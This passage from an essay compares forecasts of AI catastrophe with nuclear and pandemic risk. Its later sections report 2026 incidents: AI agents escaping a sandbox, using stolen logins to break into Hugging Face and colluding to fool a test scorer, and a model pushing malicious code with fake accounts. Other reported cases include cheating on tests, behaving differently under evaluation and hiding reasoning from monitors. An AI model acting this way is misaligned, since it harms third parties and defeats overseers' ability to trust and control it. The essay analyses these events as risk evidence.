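| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters also gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding their figure for engineered pathogens brings the total for disease to 1.8%, not far below their figure for AI.

The expert estimates for AI and nuclear weapons are hard to compare because they come from different people. The 30 AI specialists estimated the danger from AI, and the 13 nuclear specialists estimated the danger from nuclear weapons. Specialists may understand a danger best, or they may have chosen their field because they feared it. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.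 Readers pointed out both facts in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts who stayed to the end were probably more interested in existential risk than most of their colleagues.

### Nuclear war for catastrophe, AI for extinction

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures puts the chance at roughly one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear weapons.

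According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants in its nuclear forecasts reasoned that killing a tenth of humanity would take either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. They thought a war between great powers might kill that many, but most of the bombs would fall on the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would bother to target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander guessed that AI ranked first among extinction risks because it could hunt down survivors. Some participants doubted this, arguing that an AI would have little reason to put great effort into killing millions of people in remote places, or that it might look for resources in space instead.

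The experts' figure for nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', while their figure for nuclear extinction was seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. Both groups still rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, a much smaller ratio than the hundred to one in Ord's table.

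The ranking also changes with the date. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, a ratio of 50 to 1. The ratio falls to 2.5 to 1 by 2050 and to less than 2 to 1 by 2100. The experts also rate nuclear weapons the greater risk by 2030, at 1% against 0.35% for AI, but they put AI ahead by 2050, at 5% against 3.4%. Either group's forecasts could therefore justify worrying more about nuclear war over the next few years.

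Whether AI or nuclear weapons have the higher expected death toll depends on how many people a typical catastrophe would kill. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 46 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 38 million from nuclear weapons. The AI total is higher because extinction adds so much to it. At 20%, the nuclear total would be higher, at 70 million compared with 60 million for AI. The totals would be equal at about 14%. A severe nuclear winter could easily kill a larger share than that, so on these figures the superforecasters have some reason to keep nuclear war first.

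Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an additional $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as the smaller problem but the more neglected one. This is a problem for the comparative argument, which depends on the idea that more probable dangers deserve more worry.

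### The 2026 panel

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about catastrophe, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

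| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. By the institute's calculation, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

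By these numbers, all the other dangers together come to about 5% in either scenario. With rapid progress, 15% minus 10% leaves 5%. With slow progress, if 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves nearly 5%. These sums are rough, because medians don't strictly add up and a catastrophe can have more than one cause. But the ranking depends a lot on how fast AI progresses. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress more than a three in eight chance would rank AI above all the other dangers combined (10% × ⅜ + 2% × ⅝ = 5%).

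The panel seems to think rapid progress is less likely than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, 20 years later than in the rapid scenario. That median still leaves some chance that it arrives by 2030. The panel also answered before the summer's breakouts and before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

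The institute's summary gives catastrophe estimates only for the experts, so readers can't tell from it whether superforecasters still rank nuclear war above AI as a risk. It gives both groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of that at 70% and the median expert at 62%, so superforecasters don't seem complacent about AI in general. Some panellists expected disasters of this size to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

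In an MIT study published the same month, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts counted as a catastrophe anything that killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud could meet that definition without killing anyone, so these results don't conflict with the much lower estimates of the institute's panel.

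### Whose forecasts have been right

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved by then. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

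| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better here but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to move fast and happened to be right about AI. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, though, so this is only a guess.

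Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than an educated sample of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The results so far therefore don't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is the more trustworthy estimate for extinction by AI.

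The results weaken the superforecasters' ranking of nuclear war above AI. Their estimate of an AI catastrophe would only have to rise from 2.13% to just over 4% to reverse the ranking, and they made that estimate when they expected much slower progress than has occurred. A questionnaire after the tournament suggests how they might revise it. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. A proportional increase in their catastrophe estimate would put AI well ahead of nuclear war. They would still disagree with the experts, whose extinction estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

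Alexander made a similar adjustment in 2023. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament. He calculated that if the superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have reached about 5%. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most hadn't changed their minds. Nuclear risk may also have risen since 2022, as Ord thinks, so the superforecasters could update both estimates and still rank the two risks in the same order.

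Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted that the debates had gone deep enough to be worth much. Alexander quotes him as saying that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent AI progress was hype, and the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, which left little time to change anyone's mind about any one of them. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, but his account fits the results on AI benchmarks.

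The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and mostly agreed about risks with a historical record. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Several teams used past epidemics to calculate a 20–24% chance of a natural pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity. Both groups gave lower estimates because of modern medicine, 8% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters.

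Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that so few participants changed their minds because they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They suggest this was more common on distant questions, where participants would never be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were, so experts who fear AI may overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them.

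### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed: 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that at the start the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

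The researchers found moderate evidence that the two sides had listened to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought the two sides together.

They also ruled out different expectations about the next few years as the main cause of the disagreement. Participants looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. A good crux must be both important and uncertain. If a sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after some event, but gives the event only a 1% chance, they expect to learn little by waiting to see whether it happens. Allowing for how likely each answer is, one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between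 the two groups.

That example resembles a real question, which was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold if it happened. The worried group would also have changed their estimates, and they would be less afraid if 2030 passed without such a finding.

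Apart from that, different events would move each side:

- **The worried group** would respond most to news about alignment research, and to a declared war between major powers that lasted at least a year, perhaps because governments at war would pour money into AI.
- **The sceptics** would respond most to new lethal technologies and to real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

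Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities weren't strong cruxes for anyone. Sceptics of this kind wanted to see dangerous behaviour, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 are unlikely to have converted many of them.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%). The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would have some severely bad effect, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

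The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore weaker support for the manageability argument than it appears. They mostly expected the trouble to come later, because they believed the world changes slowly, and not because they expected people to keep AI safe indefinitely. The worried group started from the belief that more intelligent species tend to drive out less intelligent ones, and they trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Both starting points are hard to test by 2030.

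*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a very different method and also traced the dispute to predictions. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about cause and effect and what will happen next, and much less about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the arguments people give in public may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. But if the study is right, better evidence could in principle settle the dispute.

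### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed many more people than forecasting projects, which involve at most a few hundred. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A year earlier the median had been 5%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

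Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for a narrower outcome than the median researcher's 10%. He was talking about the death of all humans within a decade, whereas the survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive. A researcher could answer 10% and still consider Hubinger's figure wildly exaggerated. The 10% also doesn't show that researchers rank AI first, because the question doesn't cover war or disease, and someone who gave AI 10% might have given nuclear war 20%.

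AI Impacts sent nearly 20,000 invitations to people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% responded. Those who replied may have been more interested in the subject, but they could have been either more worried or more irritated by the worry. Staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented, since these companies now publish less of their research. The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. Researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like almost the same thing.

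A smaller, more recent survey asked about plausibility rather than probability. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% called it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all. Most respondents saw the main risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. Nearly half expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good.

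### What the public thinks

In October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a similar result from a September 2026 poll, taken shortly after Coxon's resignation.

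These answers fit badly with the probabilities people give. In the institute's 2026 survey, the public put the chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' 62%. An AI that destroyed humanity would pass that threshold, so many people must either expect that to happen after 2050 or say "somewhat likely" about things they think will probably not happen.

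The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also surveyed the public. People's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. A person who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% in one format and one in a hundred million in the other. One of the institute's employees wrote that the size of the difference had surprised the team. The effect was probably smaller for superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, and for experts, most of whom had opinions before they saw the question, but nobody had measured this when the institute announced the results.

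The best-known survey question that mentions AI, pandemics and nuclear war together uses the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed. But people can agree with the statement, or sign it, without ranking AI first among the three risks.

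The public's views also seem easier to change than those of the tournament's participants. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with that title and were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so the results are weak evidence about the public as a whole. The increases came mostly from newcomers to the subject. Of the ten people who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

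## Whether today's AI systems are proving controllable

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the two sides also expect different things before then. If AI is manageable, developers should find and repair faults in their systems, and the repairs should last as the systems improve. Critics expect repairs that work on weak systems to fail on strong ones, because more capable systems are better at getting round the repairs and noticing when they are being watched. Both sides expect accidents, so a single accident doesn't support either view. The events of 2026 are more informative because developers changed their methods afterwards and then tested newer models.

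### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to build an attack that uses that weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and on a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet.

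On 8 July some agents got out through a flaw in a shared software service. They found other people's login details exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the company's systems. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). It reported the break-in to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later.

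OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigate for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

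OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the shared service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but the next day agents got out through a different flaw in the same service. This is a small example of what the critics predict, although OpenAI had only patched the sandbox and hadn't yet rebuilt it.

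### Leaky sandbox or loss of control?

LeCun thinks the attack was "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed the people who designed the sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The day after OpenAI's announcement, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, similarly said that the system hadn't gone rogue and had simply cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

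The missed alarms support LeCun's criticism of the containment, as does an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their rate of attacks on forbidden systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls this result preliminary, but it suggests that ordinary customers were much better protected than Hugging Face was.

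The claim that the agents did as asked is much weaker. Wijk and his colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness. The agents' reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined it anyway, most of them quickly.

LeCun is right in another sense, because the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found cases in which an agent was rewarded for cheating during training, and cheating became more common as training went on. Byrnes raised this problem with LeCun's own design, since a machine that searches for a high score is also searching for mistakes in the scoring. OpenAI says it has patched most of the cheats it has seen, but that some still slip through as the training tasks grow more complex. Blaming the engineers is therefore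 reassuring only if they can learn to write scoring rules without such mistakes.

Others saw the attack as what AI safety researchers had been warning about. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called it the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. The agents were pursuing a goal nobody had intended, but people could still stop them. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

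OpenAI took 12 days from the first escape to do so, which is less comforting. The attack had largely faded by 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew it was happening. An attack by agents with no time limit might not have faded.

The agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone. They had a narrow goal, a test score, and collected logins and access because these helped them pursue it, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing in the investigation shows that they would have resisted being switched off. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

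### The British incident

A second incident that July is harder to blame on a faulty sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

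In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records that the attempt did no real-world harm.

LeCun could reply that giving such a model open access to the internet was bad design, and UK AISI has since tightened its rules. But many customers want agents that can use the internet. Developers can't sell those agents and also rely on isolating them from it, so they need models that stay within a task even when nothing physically stops them from leaving it.

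*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so more knowledge would not fix this fault. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

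### Evidence that developers can repair the faults

The most capable models don't cheat the most, so misbehaviour doesn't simply grow with ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives UK AISI's figures for five models on cybersecurity tests.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
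| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. The true rates may be higher because the institute's AI monitor could have missed some cases. In a separate UK AISI test, Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 showed no such increase. Results that vary with the training method support the argument that AI is manageable, since companies can choose the method.

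Anthropic's latest results are better still. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used login details or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, a more capable model released five months later, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic also replayed the British incident from shortly before the attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0–13%.

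Training a model to pass one test is of little use if it misbehaves everywhere else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models. Practice on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

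But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov can both be right, because some methods carry over to new situations and many don't. Developers may not know which kind they have used until a model is in a situation they didn't foresee.

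Alignment tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this kind of screening. But two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had produced a new model with some of the same faults.

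### When a model suspects a test

An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers designed diesel cars to do this on purpose. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes only during the test, so that the cars would pass.

Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. When UK AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

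A good score is weaker evidence when a model can suspect that it is being tested, because two models that behave very differently in everyday use can get the same score. Suppose one model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them, but breaks the rules in three of the other four. It scores 3%, the same as a second model that never thinks about tests and breaks the rules 3% of the time. If the first model suspects a test only 10% of the time in everyday use, it would misbehave in about 68% of cases (0.9 × 0.75), while the second would still misbehave in 3%.

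Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like the first model. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. To get closer to the real worry, Anthropic examined its models' internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32–36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

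Those figures suggest that awareness doesn't fully explain the better results. Mythos 5 wasn't among the three models, but if it was about as aware as they were, awareness affected only about ten more transcripts in every hundred with Mythos 5.2 than with Mythos 5, while misbehaviour in the sandbox test fell by 36 scenarios in every hundred. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but some of the improvement may be real. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models came from training and how much from the models noticing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

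Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Perhaps they treated the tests as a game. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so tests are still a fair way to compare today's models. Järviniemi and colleagues warn against excusing bad behaviour because the model thought everything was simulated, a belief Mythos 5 held about real people.

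Models become harder to test for misbehaviour as they become more capable. Redwood Research argues that if a model is good enough at recognising tests and hiding its intentions, developers shouldn't expect to catch it even if it is consistently working against them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside assessors to have access to models' internals so that they can adjust how aware a model is of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

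Monitoring could catch a faulty model that tests had missed, and developers commonly use one AI to read another's actions and written reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and expected such oversight to get harder without effective action. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is the best evidence for the critics' side, because it concerns people's ability to notice faults, which they must do before they can fix them.

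Some unreleased models have reportedly behaved worse. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and no one outside the companies can test the models.

### Delays and outside assessors

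LeCun has always said that developers won't build machines they can't make safe. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports his view, though the company released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic went further at the end of that month. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

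Six weeks is a short time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and its rivals haven't stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The delay may matter mainly as a precedent, since it shows that a leading company can choose to wait even when waiting costs money.

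UK AISI is a more complete example of an institution correcting itself. After its incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing within about two months, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI is adding several independent layers of protection to its sandboxes so that one flaw no longer lets an agent out. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), some researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

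Companies are also giving more outside groups access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and set up a system for disclosing future cases.

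The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can add, because without it the public would have had much less reason to doubt that the agents were only doing as they were told. But Wijk and his colleagues couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and interpreting the agents' actions too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

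All this access is voluntary. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much about the attack. In September, UK AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and reportedly missed several other new models because the White House wanted American officials to see them first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It did test Mythos 5.2 before release. Voluntary testing can find faults, but a company or government may not grant access when it has the most to hide.

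### From present systems to stronger ones

Even honest tests can't easily establish that a rare disaster won't happen. A hundred independent trials without misbehaviour justify 95% confidence only that the chance of misbehaviour in each trial is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million such trials. Companies can run that many, but the results apply only to situations like the ones tested, and tests are less like real use if the model can recognise them.

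We can learn more about stronger systems from failures than from successes. The cheating in July came from badly set rewards, and a more capable model with the same kind of training would have the same reason to cheat and more ways to do it. A success, however, might depend on the model's weakness. For example, the agents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning, but later models may leave less.

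The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance at about 1% that, by 2030, leading models would be found able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The agents in July did acquire resources (other people's logins and computers), but METR's staff did not investigate whether they could copy themselves or avoid deactivation. A sceptic could reasonably raise that 1%. Those who worry about catastrophe should also accept that Anthropic's training has probably made its models behave better, and that every system so far has stopped when people shut it down.

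## Whether AI risk can be separated from disease and war

An AI that did exactly what its user asked could still contribute to a catastrophe if the user wanted to make a biological weapon. Etzioni's comparison of a deadly AI with a deadly virus leaves out a virus that somebody makes with an AI's help. The comparative argument treats AI, disease and violence as separate risks to weigh against each other, so it needs a rule for deciding which of them such a virus counts under.

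### Counting a pandemic that AI helped to cause

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century, and that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from pandemics that nobody could cause without AI. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe with no disease involved, and that at most one of these events can happen. The total risk is then 8%. Disease is the larger risk, at 5% to 3%, if the pandemics that require AI are counted as disease, but AI is larger by the same margin if they are counted as AI risk.

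| Where the 2 points go | Pandemics | AI | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pandemics, because a disease kills the victims | 5% | 3% | Pandemics |
| With AI, because the pandemic needed it | 3% | 5% | AI |
| Half with each | 4% | 4% | Neither |
| With both | 5% | 5% | Neither |

The total risk is the same in every row. The figures in the last row add up to 10% because they count AI-assisted pandemics twice, but they still show how much the total risk would fall if one cause were removed. It would fall by 5 percentage points either if AI disappeared or if doctors could stop every pandemic. AI-assisted pandemics need both a pathogen and AI, so removing either prevents them.

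Real forecasts have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel for the chance of a catastrophe from any source and the chance of one "directly caused by AI". A panellist who expects a terrorist to make a virus with a chatbot's advice has to decide whether that counts as direct. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe and disease about 1.8%. If 0.17 percentage points of the AI figure were for AI-assisted pandemics, counting them under disease instead would make the two about equal. Ord's ranking of AI above engineered pandemics is much less sensitive to this choice, since a third of his AI figure would have to move to make the two equal.

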